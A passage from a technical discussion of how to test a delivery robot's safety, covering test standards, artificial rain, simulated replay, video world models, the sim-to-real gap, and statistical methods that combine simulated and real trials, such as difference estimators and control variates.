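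The limits also exclude many of the conditions in which a braking system is most likely to fail. Dusk and most lit streets at night fall between 0.2 and 2,000 lux, so neither the day test nor the night test covers them. The limits also rule out wet roads and glare from a low sun. Testers keep vehicles and other objects that aren't part of the test at least 7.4 m away on either side of the car's path. Passing a test under these limits would therefore be very little evidence that a delivery robot can brake safely on a crowded, wet pavement at dusk.

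Robot standards tend to be looser. *Standard Practice for Documenting Environmental Conditions* (2025), from the standards body ASTM, gives bands for recording the conditions of a robot test but doesn't limit those conditions. A slope of 0 to 3% is level 1, and a floor is "flat" if its height varies by no more than 6 mm over 3 m. Any surface that varies by more than 51 mm over 3 m goes into a single band called "outdoor", so a ploughed field and a pavement with a dropped kerb could get the same label. UL 3100, a safety standard that the ASTM document cites, does set a range for slopes. It requires automated guided vehicles to work fully on slopes of up to 3%.

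The international test for robot navigation, ISO's *Robotics — Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots* (2024), covers only indoor environments, though an annex explains how to adapt it for outdoor use. The standard also states that it does not apply to verifying safety requirements. Its results would help a buyer compare two robots, but a good result would not be evidence that either is safe.

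The maker could use a track to restage the trip on which A passed 0.4 m from the man with the phone. A dummy on a motorised base can cross the robot's path at the same speed and angle every time, with its position accurate to within a few centimetres. A and B can each approach it 50 times, and nobody gets hurt if one fails to stop. But the dummy never looks up, hesitates or steps the wrong way, so the test measures how the robot detects and avoids a moving object, not how a person and a robot get past each other.

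### Artificial rain

A few facilities can produce rain and fog, but researchers still rarely use them. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of simulated and real driving tests and found only three that used a weather chamber.

The rain intensity labelled on a test chamber's control panel is not a reliable measure of the rain it produces. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from the CARISSMA outdoor rain field in Germany and the PAVIN fog and rain chamber in France.

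| Facility | Setting (mm per hour) | Measured average (mm per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 |
| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 |
| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 |
| PAVIN | 101 | 83 |
| PAVIN | 175 | 139 |

If the maker tested A at one facility and B at the other, both at "50 mm per hour", B would face about 25% more rain than A or 20% less, depending on which facility tested which. The difference in rain would confound the results, as in the comparison of a dry week with a wet one, but here the two tests would look identical because their settings match.

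The drops in artificial rain also differ from those in real rain. Xia and colleagues compared artificial rain with more than 10,000 one-minute samples of real rain, recorded over a year in Zhengzhou, China. In real rain, larger drops fall faster. The artificial rain contained a great many small, slow drops, probably in part because the nozzles broke the water into a fine spray. Drop size and speed affect how rain scatters the laser pulses of a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with light.

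Rain also varied within a single lane. Xia and colleagues measured it at 45 points in an area 2.4 m wide and 7.2 m long, with the facility set to drizzle. The two best lines for a test vehicle were less than half a metre apart, but one had the equivalent of 11.5 mm of rain per hour and the other 8.3 mm. They scored 0.43 and 0.46 for realism, on a scale where 1 would mean the same pattern of drops as real rain, so even the best lines did not closely imitate it.

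Differences in artificial raindrops can reverse a finding. Xia and colleagues describe an earlier chamber study in which a lidar received fewer returns from its target as the rain grew heavier, but more again at 120 mm per hour. The experimenters had changed the nozzles to reach that intensity, which also changed the drops. Someone who knew only the rainfall intensities might have concluded that the lidar's performance recovers in very heavy rain.

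Artificial rain can still be very useful for comparing robot versions A and B, provided that both follow the same path under the same nozzles, with their runs in random order. Unrealistic drops then affect both versions, although not necessarily equally if B relies more on lidar. Artificial rain is less suitable for estimating the event rate on rainy streets. The real rain in the reference samples reached only 20 mm per hour, while the published settings at Jtown, a Japanese facility, start at 30 mm per hour. Test chambers also lack pedestrians hurrying along with umbrellas held low.

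### Types of simulated replay

A simulator can in principle recreate the whole scene, including the light and the man with the phone. Suppose the maker has A's log from that noon trip and wants to know what B would have done. The maker can find out in several ways, which differ in how much comes from the log and how much the computer must calculate.

| Type of replay | What comes from records | What the computer works out |
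|---|---|---|
| Open loop | All sensor data and everyone's movements | B's commands, which have no effect |
| Closed loop, fixed people | The street and other people's paths | The robot's motion and new sensor data |
| Closed loop, reacting people | The street and everyone's starting positions | The same, plus how people respond |
| Scene rebuilt from images | The look of the background | The view from each new camera position |
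| Physics engine | Measurements such as size, mass and friction | All motion and contact |
| Video model | The first images | Every later image |

The types overlap in practice. A simulator may use a rebuilt scene for the background and a physics engine for the objects in it.

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes open-loop replay as the simplest form of replay. Version B receives the images that version A's camera recorded, and the maker checks what B would have commanded. This works well for comparing perception because both versions process exactly the same pixels, so if B detects the man half a second before A did, the difference is real.

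The method stops working once B's commands would have changed the robot's motion. If B commands the robot to brake, the next image still comes from a robot moving at 1.2 m/s. If B steers 5° away from A's course, the robot should be 10 cm off the recorded path after one second and 31 cm off after three, so the images no longer show what its camera would have seen. The review by Lambertenghi and colleagues cites several studies in which tests on recorded data and closed-loop tests identified different inputs as causing failures.

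Closed-loop replay solves this by moving the simulated robot as B commands and computing new sensor data from each new position. The easiest option is to leave everyone else on their recorded paths. *DriveE2E* (2025) does this for cars at rebuilt road junctions, using the recorded paths of real vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. This is realistic as long as the tested car behaves like the recorded traffic, but the others can't respond if it behaves differently. If B stops earlier than A did, a cyclist who had room to pass behind A may ride into B, and the replay shows a collision that would not have happened. Replay can also miss a collision that would have happened, which is more dangerous. If A sounded its horn and the man jumped aside, he will jump aside in the replay even if B never detected him and made no sound.

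Giving the simulated people a model of behaviour lets them react, but the result then depends on the model. Almost any software will look safe if the simulated pedestrians are very good at avoiding robots, while clumsy ones will produce false alarms. Behaviour also varies from place to place, so a model based on the quieter of Cheon and Shin's two Seoul districts, where passers-by stopped to look at the robot, would probably underestimate the danger in the crowded one.

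Rebuilt scenes are meant to look realistic. The usual method, Gaussian splatting, turns photographs of a place into millions of small coloured blobs that a computer can draw from any angle. Where there are too few photographs, the result has holes, warped surfaces or "floaters", which are stray blobs hanging in the air. Rain is difficult to reproduce because the method combines many photographs into one fixed scene. It cannot properly represent a drop on the lens, which moves with the camera. The glare on wet paving also changes as the robot moves.

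To compute how objects move and touch, physics engines need values for mass, friction and stiffness that may never have been measured. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot arms in rebuilt scenes, used a language model to estimate the mass and friction of each object. Objects in the simulator tended to slide slowly out of the gripper, so the researchers attached an object to the gripper as soon as both fingers touched it. This removed the unrealistic sliding but also made it impossible for the robot to drop something because of a weak grip.

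A simulator may predict the outcome of a movement correctly without reproducing the movement itself accurately. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares simulated and real J-turns, in which a car driving backwards spins round to face the other way. The two real turns rotated the car by 179° and 171°, close to the simulated average of 182°. But the highest rate of rotation was 40° per second on the real car and 208° per second in the simulator, mostly because the real car was going more slowly. The simulator could therefore be accurate enough to test whether the turn succeeds, but not whether the car would roll over.

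### Video world models

A video world model is a neural network trained on video to predict the next image from the images so far and the robot's latest action. It uses neither a map nor a physics engine. The policy chooses an action in response to each predicted image, and the network then predicts the next image, until the task ends.

*RoboWorld* (2026) used such a model to repeat the RoboArena comparisons, starting from the first images of real trials. Running eight policies took 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor, and another AI model, GPT-4o, scored the videos. The ranking closely matched the one from real robots, and the match improved with more trials. This is an inexpensive way to decide which of the eight policies to test further.

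The network can invent things. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) warn in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that these models are prone to hallucination and still have trouble with real physics. A cup may appear in the gripper although the fingers missed it. On a generated pavement, a child who walks behind a parked van might never reappear, and the robot would complete its trip without a safety event.

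Anyone checking a simulated video of a robot has to judge both whether the robot did well and whether the video shows what would really have happened. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) call a video outcome-preserving if it ends in the same success or failure as the real run would have. When there is no real run to compare it with, a person usually has to decide. That may work for a dropped cup, which looks wrong to most people, but a viewer can't tell when the simulation has left out a child who would have been there. Running more trials reduces the noise in a ranking but doesn't correct that omission.

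### Measuring the sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between what a system does in simulation and what it does in the matching real trial. To measure it, testers need paired trials of the same situation, one real and one simulated. In their review, Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two harmful results: false confidence, where the system succeeds in simulation but fails in reality, and false alarms, where the reverse happens.

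Suppose the maker pairs 100 real trips with 100 simulated ones and finds six safety events in each set. Both event rates are 6%. If five of the events happened on the same trips in both sets, the correlation between the paired results is 0.82, and the simulator missed only one real event. If no events happened on the same trips, the correlation is −0.06, and the simulator missed all six. In that case, its overall rate was right by luck and would probably be wrong on another set of streets.

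Even a perfect simulator would not match every real trial, because some failures depend on chance. Suppose a robot has an event on half of its attempts at a certain crossing, and nothing in the log predicts which ones. A perfect simulator would also produce events on half of the attempts, but the correlation between simulated and real outcomes would be about zero. On a track, the maker can repeat a real trial several times to see how much agreement to expect. Street trials can't be repeated, so the maker has to compare real and simulated event rates within groups of similar trips, and check whether the failures are of the same kind and in the same places.

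Robotics papers more often compare whole systems. They plot each policy's simulated score against its real one and calculate Pearson's correlation, which is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. A second measure, the mean maximum rank violation, looks only at the order. As *SimFoundry* (2026) explains, it finds, for each policy, the other policies that the simulation puts on the wrong side of it, takes the largest real difference among them, and averages the results:

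$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|x_i-x_j|\cdot I_{ij}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the real score of policy $i$, and $I_{ij}$ is 1 if simulation reverses the order of $i$ and $j$ and 0 otherwise. A value of zero means simulation ranks all the policies correctly.

The maker might get these results for three versions of its software:

| Version | Real event rate | Simulated event rate |
|---|---|---|
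| A | 6% | 2.0% |
| B | 3% | 1.0% |
| C | 2% | 1.2% |

The correlation is 0.91. Simulation reverses the order of only B and C, whose real rates are 1 percentage point apart, so the rank violation is $(0+1+1)/3$, or 0.67 points. The simulator still understates the event rate by more than 60% on average, even though both figures look good. If the maker's limit for release is 2%, a maker relying on the simulated rate will release B, which has a real rate of 3%.

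If C's simulated rate had been 0.67%, every simulated rate would have been exactly a third of the real one. The correlation would then be 1 and the rank violation 0, and the maker would still have released B. Neither measure changes when all the simulated rates shrink by the same factor. That could easily happen if simulated pedestrians step aside a little too readily for every version.

A high correlation is also easier to get when the policies' success rates are far apart. Almost any simulator can separate a policy that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 10%. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that Pearson's correlation can be unstable when the real success rates are close together. They usually are close when a maker compares an update with the software it replaces.

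### Robot arms: good rankings, poor rates

Nishizawa and colleagues rebuilt three laboratory scenes from video and compared two policies on each of three tasks, moving a cup, a roll of tape and a pen. Each policy made 20 real and 80 simulated runs per task and scene. In eight of the nine comparisons, the policy that did better in simulation also did better on the real robots, a result that coin tosses would produce only about 2% of the time. Yet the simulated success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 31 percentage points. With so few runs, even a perfect simulator could have been off by up to about 10 points on average, so chance explains only a minor part of the error.

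Simulation got one comparison wrong. The first policy succeeded in 40% of real runs and 38% of simulated ones, while the second succeeded in 35% of real runs and 74% of simulated ones. An error that affects both policies equally cancels out of a comparison, but here the simulator greatly overestimated only the second. The real difference was a single run out of 20, so the real order is uncertain too.

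The researchers then deliberately damaged the rebuilt scenes. Originally, the two policies for one of the tape tasks had 15 and 14 successes in 80 simulated runs. Cutting a hole in the virtual ceiling changed this to 1 and 9, a statistically significant difference in the wrong direction. The ceiling is irrelevant to putting tape in a box, but it was in view of the wide-angle cameras on the robot's wrists. When the researchers rebuilt the scenes from a narrower camera view and with a random 30% of the images removed, the number of correct rankings fell from eight to six.

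Nishizawa and colleagues tried five ways of using standard image quality scores to predict which scenes would give reliable rankings. The best was right in 32 of 45 cases, whereas assuming that every ranking was reliable would have been right in 35.

Other studies of robot arms have found the same combination. In *DREAM* (2026), simulation ranked three policies correctly on both of two tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. But in all but one case, the simulated success rate was 7 to 14 percentage points too low. Three policies have only six possible orders, so a correct ranking on one task isn't strong evidence. *RoboLab* (2026) ranked four policies in the same order as RoboArena, which would happen by chance 1 time in 24.

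*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, published in 2025, reports that simulated and real success rates followed the same trend during training. When packing a soft toy, one policy performed best after 5,000 training steps and much worse after 7,000, in both simulation and reality. This agreement is enough to choose which version of a policy to keep. The success rates themselves sometimes differed, partly because each was based on only 16 to 27 runs.

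These errors would be far too large for the delivery robot. An error of 7 percentage points is tolerable when policies succeed 40% or 80% of the time, but the real event rates of A and B are 6% and 3%. The maker also can't apply a standard correction, because DREAM's success rates were mostly too low, while one in the other study was double the real rate.

RoboLab also runs its policies under different simulated lighting, but it compares simulation with real robots only through a single overall ranking, so it can't show whether a change in light has the same effect in both. The effect may differ if the simulator lacks automatic exposure. In Cowling's dim-light test, the real camera's automatic exposure probably made up for most of the lost light. A simulator without that feature would have given the policies a nearly black image and might have shown a serious weakness that the real robot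 didn't have.

### A small car in four kinds of test

The results for driving are less reassuring, even for rankings. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tested two driving systems in a small model car on indoor tracks with obstacles. One was a neural network that turned camera images directly into steering. The other was a modular system that located obstacles with a depth sensor and then planned a path around them.

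The researchers tested both systems in full simulation and on the real track, and also in two ways that combined the two. In the first, the real car drove on the real floor while its software received only simulated sensor data. In the second, called mixed reality, the software received real sensor data with virtual obstacles drawn into it. On an easy course every run succeeded. On a harder course, and in a room that the camera system had not seen in training, the numbers of failed runs were:

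| Kind of test | Camera system, harder course | Modular system, harder course | Camera system, new room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| Full simulation | 5 of 5 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Real car, simulated sensors | 5 of 5 | 2 of 8 | Not tested |
| Mixed reality | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 3 |

On the harder course, the modular system failed half its real runs and the camera system failed none, yet the results of full simulation would have led a tester to choose the modular system. In the new room, none of the camera system's real failures appeared in simulation.

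The researchers traced the modular system's failures by giving it the exact positions of the obstacles instead of letting it find them. The system then succeeded in all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones. The simulated depth sensor's data had been too clean to reveal the mistakes the software makes with a real sensor. The simulated car also moved differently from the real one (its left turns had a radius 45% too small), but this affected the outcome less.

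Mixed reality matched the real number of failures every time, and the modular system's collisions happened at the same obstacle. But the experiment was small. With eight runs each, a split of 4 failures to 0 could be chance ($p=0.08$), although 5 to 0 out of five is much harder to attribute to chance ($p=0.008$). The experiment also used a model car on two indoor tracks, with no weather.

Mixed reality would suit the delivery robot in some ways. The robot could drive along an empty yard while a virtual man with a phone crosses in front of it, and the maker could repeat the same crossing as often as it likes with no risk to anyone. But the light, the rain and the paving would be whatever they were that day, so the maker would still have to run A and B in blocks.

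Tests like this one are in the minority. Of the 235 studies in the later review, 132 directly compared simulated results with real ones, but only 34 measured a safety outcome such as collisions, while 107 compared the output of the sensors or perception software. A realistic image helps, but the study of the ceiling hole shows how hard it is to tell from an image whether the robot will behave realistically.

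### What a replay is evidence of

Some engineers will see replay in simulation as the only exact way to compare two systems, because both can meet the same person at the same moment in the same light, which no street or track allows. They would have the maker do most of its comparisons in simulation and use the street only as a final check.

Even simulated tests can give different results when rerun. Lambertenghi and colleagues note this of some simulators in their review, and it happened in Abbas and Seraj's simulated tests of an unedited policy.

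*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* argues that a replay in simulation is evidence only about the simulator, not the robot, until it has been checked against real trials. Researchers should therefore use paired measurements from simulation and real trials to establish whether a simulator is useful, the paper argues, rather than assume it is because its images look realistic.

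The first view is convincing when the goal is to find bugs. If B freezes on a recorded trip because of a coding error, an engineer can correct the error and run the same trip again, and it hardly matters whether the simulated paving has the right friction. The second view is much stronger when the test is meant to support a claim about harm to people. A million replays with an event rate of 1% give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.02 percentage points for the rate in the simulator, but the rate on the street could still be 3%.

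The maker should restage on a track both the trips on which B failed in simulation and a random sample of those on which it succeeded. Restaging only the failures will show which of them don't occur on the track, but it can't reveal trips on which B succeeds in simulation and fails on the track. With enough paired trials, methods such as Sim2Val and SureSim can correct for some of the simulator's error, not just detect it.

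Simulators are hardest to check against real tests in the most dangerous conditions. In the study of J-turns, the researchers used simulation to find where a real test would be least risky, then drove the real car there at about 6 m/s. This was sensible because a failed turn can end in a rollover, but it left the simulator unchecked at the speeds where a mistake would do the most harm. The delivery robot's maker has an advantage over most car makers because the robot is small and slow enough to test against dummies at full speed on wet paving.

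A simulator that has proved accurate for A may still be inaccurate for B. If engineers tuned B by running it in that simulator thousands of times, they may have adapted it to the simulator's peculiarities, such as pedestrians who always step to the left. B's score in simulation would then be too high, while A's would not. The maker should therefore include B in the paired trials, even if it has already checked the simulator thoroughly with A.

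## Combining simulated and real trials in one estimate

Paired trials measure a simulator's error, and the maker can also use them to remove that error from an estimate. It simulates many situations, runs a few of them for real, and corrects the simulated average by the average difference it finds on the pairs. (All figures for the delivery robot in this section are invented.)

Suppose the maker wants to know how close a robot running software B comes to pedestrians on an average trip, and scores each trip by the smallest distance between the robot and a person. The robot makes 100 real trips at times and places drawn at random from the target conditions. Engineers then rebuild each trip in the simulator and run B there. They also simulate B in 900 other situations from the service log that B was never tested in on the street.

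| Trials | Number | Simulated average | Real average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 100 | 1.30 m | 1.10 m |
| Further simulations | 900 | 1.40 m | Not measured |

Across the pairs, the simulator overestimates by an average of 0.20 m. Subtracting that from 1.40 m gives an estimate of 1.20 m. This is higher than the real average of 1.10 m because, judging by the simulations, the 100 real trips happened to be tighter than usual. The maker never has to repeat a real trip, since each one is simulated after it happens.

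Let $y_i$ be the real score of pair $i$, $f_i$ its simulated score, and $f'_j$ the score of further simulation $j$. With $n$ pairs and $k$ further simulations, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}f'_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-f_i).$$

This estimate is right on average even if the simulator is badly wrong. Let $\mu$ be the true average over the target conditions and $F$ the average the simulator would give over the same conditions. The first term averages $F$ and the second averages $\mu-F$, so their sum averages $\mu$. A simulator that produced random numbers would make the estimate noisier but would not bias it.

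$F$ cancels only if it is the same in both terms, so the real trips and the further simulations must both be random draws from the target conditions. Engineers must also rebuild both sets in the same way, which is easy to get wrong. If simulated pedestrians follow their recorded paths, those in the paired simulations have already reacted to B, while those in simulations built from the service log have reacted to A. B might then keep a larger distance in the paired simulations even if the situations were alike, and this difference would bias the estimate. Using one model of pedestrian behaviour for both sets would avoid this.

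Engineers also must not use the pairs to develop the simulator. If they adjust the simulated friction until the simulator matches the 100 real trips, its errors on those trips will be smaller than on new ones. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that reusing data this way makes confidence intervals too narrow.

In machine learning, this method is called prediction-powered inference. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that survey statisticians already had the same formula, which they call the difference estimator.

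### How many real trials a simulation is worth

The maker can improve the formula by multiplying all the simulated scores by a weight $\beta$, which should be small if the simulator predicts real scores poorly. The simulated score is then a control variate, a quantity that varies with the one the maker wants to know and whose own average is cheap to estimate. Luo and colleagues show in *Sim2Val* that with the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

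$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\rho^2\right)\operatorname{Var}(y),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the real and simulated scores of the same situations. Real trials alone would give $\operatorname{Var}(y)/n$. Dividing $n$ by the bracket therefore gives the number of real trials that would be equally informative. For 100 pairs, the results are:

| Correlation | With 900 further simulations | With unlimited simulations |
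|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 129 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 179 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 369 | 526 |
| 1 | 1,000 | No limit |

Because the formula squares the correlation, a moderately good simulator helps little. At a correlation of 0.5, even a billion simulations would improve the estimate only as much as 33 more real trips. Improving the simulator is then a better use of money than running it longer.

A simulator can have a large error and still be useful, as long as the error is steady. If it always overstates the distance by exactly half a metre, its results have a correlation of 1 with the real ones, and a single pair of simulated and real trials would be enough to correct it. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) makes this point about one such method, for which the ideal simulator is the one whose difference from reality is closest to constant.

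The correlation in the formula also differs from the one robotics papers usually report, which compares whole policies rather than trials of a single policy. For example, *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents for the physical world, reports that *RoboWorld* has a correlation of 0.989 with real results across policies. A simulator can rank the average scores of eight policies nearly perfectly and still be unable to predict which of one policy's trials will fail. Such a simulator would add almost nothing to the combined estimate. The survey recommends that every report of simulated results state whether any paired real trials exist, and how many.

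With few pairs, using the simulator may even make the estimate less precise, because the maker has to estimate the best weight from those pairs, which adds noise. Mani and colleagues calculated that for normally distributed scores and unlimited simulations, the correlation must exceed $1/\sqrt{n-2}$ for simulation to help. The threshold is 0.24 for $n = 20$ pairs and 0.13 for $n = 60$.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for planning the number of real measurements, but the planner must know roughly how good the predictions are. A small pilot gives only an imprecise estimate of this. If the maker finds a correlation of 0.5 in 30 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.73. With 900 further simulations, 100 pairs could then give the same precision as anywhere from 103 to 192 real trials.

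### Driving logs and a walking robot

*Sim2Val* reports one of the largest gains so far. Luo and colleagues took real driving logs of 138 events at intersections and re-created each in a simulator that rebuilds scenes from recorded sensor data. They also simulated 781 further events. For the closest distance to another vehicle, the real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.995, and the variance of the estimated average fell by 83%. Real driving alone would have needed 807 samples to do as well. (They calculated this number and did not collect the samples. Even a perfect simulator could not have raised it above 919, the total number of events.)

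This was probably a favourable case. The same software drove the real and simulated cars in each pair, and the log largely determined where the other vehicles were, so the simulated car's distance from them could not differ much from the real car's.

The same method barely helped with a four-legged robot. Luo and colleagues commanded the robot to walk at various speeds and in various directions, and measured how far its actual velocity was from the command over two seconds. They had 200 pairs of simulated and real trials and 400 further simulations, but the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.07, so the variance of the estimate fell by only 0.3%.

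They then used some of the pairs to train a model that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the command. With 50 training pairs, this raised the correlation to 0.62. They report that matching their best result without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests, but this figure seems to leave out the pairs used for training. The variance was only 6% lower than with all 200 real tests and no simulation, a reduction that about 13 more real tests would also have achieved.

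### Toy food on a table

Badithela and colleagues tested their version of the method, SureSim, on a robot arm. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. In each analysis they drew 60 objects at random to serve as pairs, and repeated this 100 times.

The first policy tested with SureSim had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the trials measured how well it handled other objects. A run could earn partial credit, for instance for grasping an object but dropping it. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With simulations of up to 700 more objects, SureSim needed over 25% fewer hardware trials, so 60 pairs of real and simulated trials gave about as precise an estimate as 80 real trials alone.

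The second policy was a general-purpose model that put objects into a box from four start positions. The correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%. Running more than about 500 additional simulations brought little further benefit.

Badithela and colleagues then left out the fourth start position. The correlation dropped to about −0.05, and SureSim no longer saved any trials. The fourth position had been harder than the others both on the real robot and in the simulator, which had apparently produced most of the correlation. From the other three positions, the real robot earned 98% of the available credit on average, so there were few failures to predict. The differences between real and simulated scores had about twice the variance of the real scores (0.029 against 0.014), so correcting the simulated average gave a noisier estimate than using the real trials alone.

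This matters for safety tests because trials of a robot fit for release will resemble those from the three easy positions more than those from the fourth. A simulator whose results correlated with real ones across a mixture of good and bad trials may be of little use once nearly all the trials go well.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to draw both sets of objects from the same population. The additional objects came from online collections of 3D models, which Badithela and colleagues filtered to resemble the real ones. In simulation, the second policy scored 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the additional ones. The formula treats such a gap as chance variation in which real objects were sampled, and lowers the estimate from about 0.83 to 0.78. That correction is wrong if the online objects were simply harder.

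### Intervals that are too narrow

An unbiased estimate can still have a misleading confidence interval. Badithela and colleagues object that the intervals in *Sim2Val* have no guarantee in small samples. *Sim2Val* uses the same pairs of simulated and real trials to choose the weight that minimizes the estimated variance and then to estimate the variance that remains, so it can underestimate the remaining variance.

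In a test on artificial data with a known average, using 100 pairs and up to 10,000 further simulations, the *Sim2Val* intervals contained the true average less often than they should have at lower confidence levels when the correlation was high. The problem grew with the number of simulations, but it did not occur at the 99% level. The failures occurred where the *Sim2Val* intervals were narrower than SureSim's, so a user could mistake the error for greater precision.

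These tests evaluate a rival's method, but the theory in *No Free Lunch* supports their results. Mani and colleagues found that choosing the weight and estimating the variance from the same data tends to produce intervals that are too narrow. They recommend splitting the pairs in half, choosing the weight on one half and estimating the average on the other, then swapping. Luo and colleagues also note that reusing the pairs causes a small bias in the estimate, which separate data would remove. Their driving result comes from 138 pairs with a very high correlation. This is fairly close to the setting where the method had trouble in the artificial tests, so the figure of 807 may be somewhat optimistic.

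SureSim fixes the weight at 1 and builds its interval by a betting method related to the one in N-SCORE. The interval is valid for any number of pairs, provided that the scores have a fixed range and the situations are random draws. This guarantee makes the interval wider, so the 60 pairs with a correlation of 0.72 were worth only 80 real trials, compared with about 115 by the variance formula. For a claim about safety, the maker should probably accept the wider interval.

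### Pairs from sunshine do not correct simulated rain

Suppose B's real and simulated event rates are as follows, though the maker doesn't yet know the real ones:

| Condition | Share of trips | Simulated event rate | Real event rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 1% | 2% |
| Rain | 10% | 3% | 12% |
| All | 100% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

If the maker collects all its pairs on dry days, it will find that the simulator's rate is 1 percentage point too low. Adding 1 point to the simulated rate in all weather gives 2.2% overall and 4% in rain, but the true rates are 3.0% and 12%. Simulating more rain would narrow the interval around the rain estimate without correcting it.

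The correlation does not carry over from one kind of weather to another either. The simulator may predict trouble well in sunshine, when trouble comes from narrow pavements that it reproduces accurately, but poorly in rain, when trouble comes from drops on the lens that it doesn't reproduce. Pooling both kinds of weather can hide this. If the simulator correctly makes all rainy trips harder than dry ones but doesn't separate dangerous rainy trips from harmless ones, the correlation could be 0.6 over all trips and zero among rainy trips. The fourth start position had the same effect in the SureSim experiment.

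The maker therefore needs pairs in each condition that matters. It can correct the simulated rate separately for each condition and then weight the corrected rates by each condition's share of service. The rainy pairs should come from several wet days, because the simulator's error probably also varies from day to day.

If conditions vary continuously, dividing them into groups wastes information. *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (Sui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate an average at one chosen point, such as 10 mm of rain per hour, by giving more weight to measurements made under similar conditions. The method uses predictions to narrow the confidence interval and corrects them with real measurements. It still needs real trials in similar rainfall, and it was not developed for robots.

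### Borrowing from older software

Trials cannot always be paired exactly. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) ran a block-stacking experiment but could not reproduce the real block positions in simulation without special tracking equipment. They also wanted to use driving records from earlier software, but these covered different situations from the new version's records.

One solution replaces the paired simulation with a neural network that predicts a system's score from a description of the situation, such as an image of the scene. Testers can train the network on data from almost any source, including simulations, older software or driving in another country. They then use the usual formula, which adds the average prediction over many situations to the average difference between real and predicted scores on a few real trials. These real trials correct any error the network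 learned from the other data, as long as the network was not trained on them.

In one study, the current version of a driving policy had 200 test results, and five earlier versions had 1,000 each. Using the earlier results helped reduce the variance of the estimate by 38.4%, so the 200 tests were about as informative as 325 would have been alone. The study used a more realistic kind of simulation in place of real driving. In another study, data from the United States helped estimate how accurately a policy planned its path in Germany, with a variance 15–20% lower than with German tests alone.

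This gives the delivery robot's maker a safer way to reuse A's record than assuming that B is no worse than A. A's trips can train a network to recognise difficult situations, and B's trips then correct the predictions. If B has trouble in entirely different places, A's record helps little but does not bias the estimate. However, B's trips and the situations over which the maker averages the predictions must still be drawn at random from the target conditions, so even many trips by A in rain cannot replace testing B in rain.

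### Why averages say little about rare harm

None of this helps much with a serious injury that happens once in 100,000 trips. The 100 pairs will almost certainly contain no injury, real or simulated. Every difference is then zero, so the correction is zero and the estimate is just the simulator's injury rate. The usual formula for the interval would also include no uncertainty from the correction.

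A hundred real trips without an injury rule out only injury rates above about 3%, which is 3,000 times the rate in question. The simulator might render some pedestrians more clearly than the robot would see them on a real trip, and miss every injury caused by the robot failing to see them. The pairs of simulated and real trips would not show this error, and the maker could run a million simulations without learning anything about those injuries.

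The gain is modest even for the more frequent safety events. Suppose 2% of real trips and 2% of simulated trips have an event, and half of the real events also occur in the matching simulation. The correlation between real and simulated outcomes is then about 0.49. With 100 pairs of real and simulated trips and 900 further simulations, the approximate margin of error falls from 2.7 percentage points to 2.4, which is still larger than the 2% event rate.

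A continuous score allows more precision, but the average distance can be good even when a few trips go very badly. Luo and colleagues acknowledge in *Sim2Val* that average performance may not capture what matters for safety, and suggest extending the method to the worst outcomes.

Statisticians have begun to do this outside robotics. *QuEst* (Deng, Zollo and colleagues, 2025) estimates the average of the worst share of outcomes, such as the average toxicity of the worst 25% of a chatbot's answers. It calculates that average from many predictions, then corrects it by the difference between the real and predicted tails in a smaller sample. *On prediction-powered inference for quantile regression via convolution smoothing* (2026) estimates how a percentile changes with recorded conditions. A maker could use this method to study how the smallest 5% of distances change as the light fades.

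Both methods' guarantees hold only approximately, in large samples, and assume that the real and predicted data come from the same population. Both methods also need some real outcomes in the tail, and 100 real trips provide 25 for the worst 25% but only one for the worst 1%. *X4Val*, published in June 2026, still lists tail risks as future work.

Yang and colleagues also used control variates to adjust their importance-sampling results. This gives a more precise estimate of the crash rate in the simulator, but it does not show whether that rate applies to the road.

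Simulation can help testers study rare harm even when it doesn't produce a rate. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes how a team at Google DeepMind searched for unsafe behaviour in simulation and then reproduced it on a real robot. A single failure found this way is enough reason to fix the software if it is confirmed on a test track with a dummy, regardless of how often it would have occurred in service.

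### Comparing A with B

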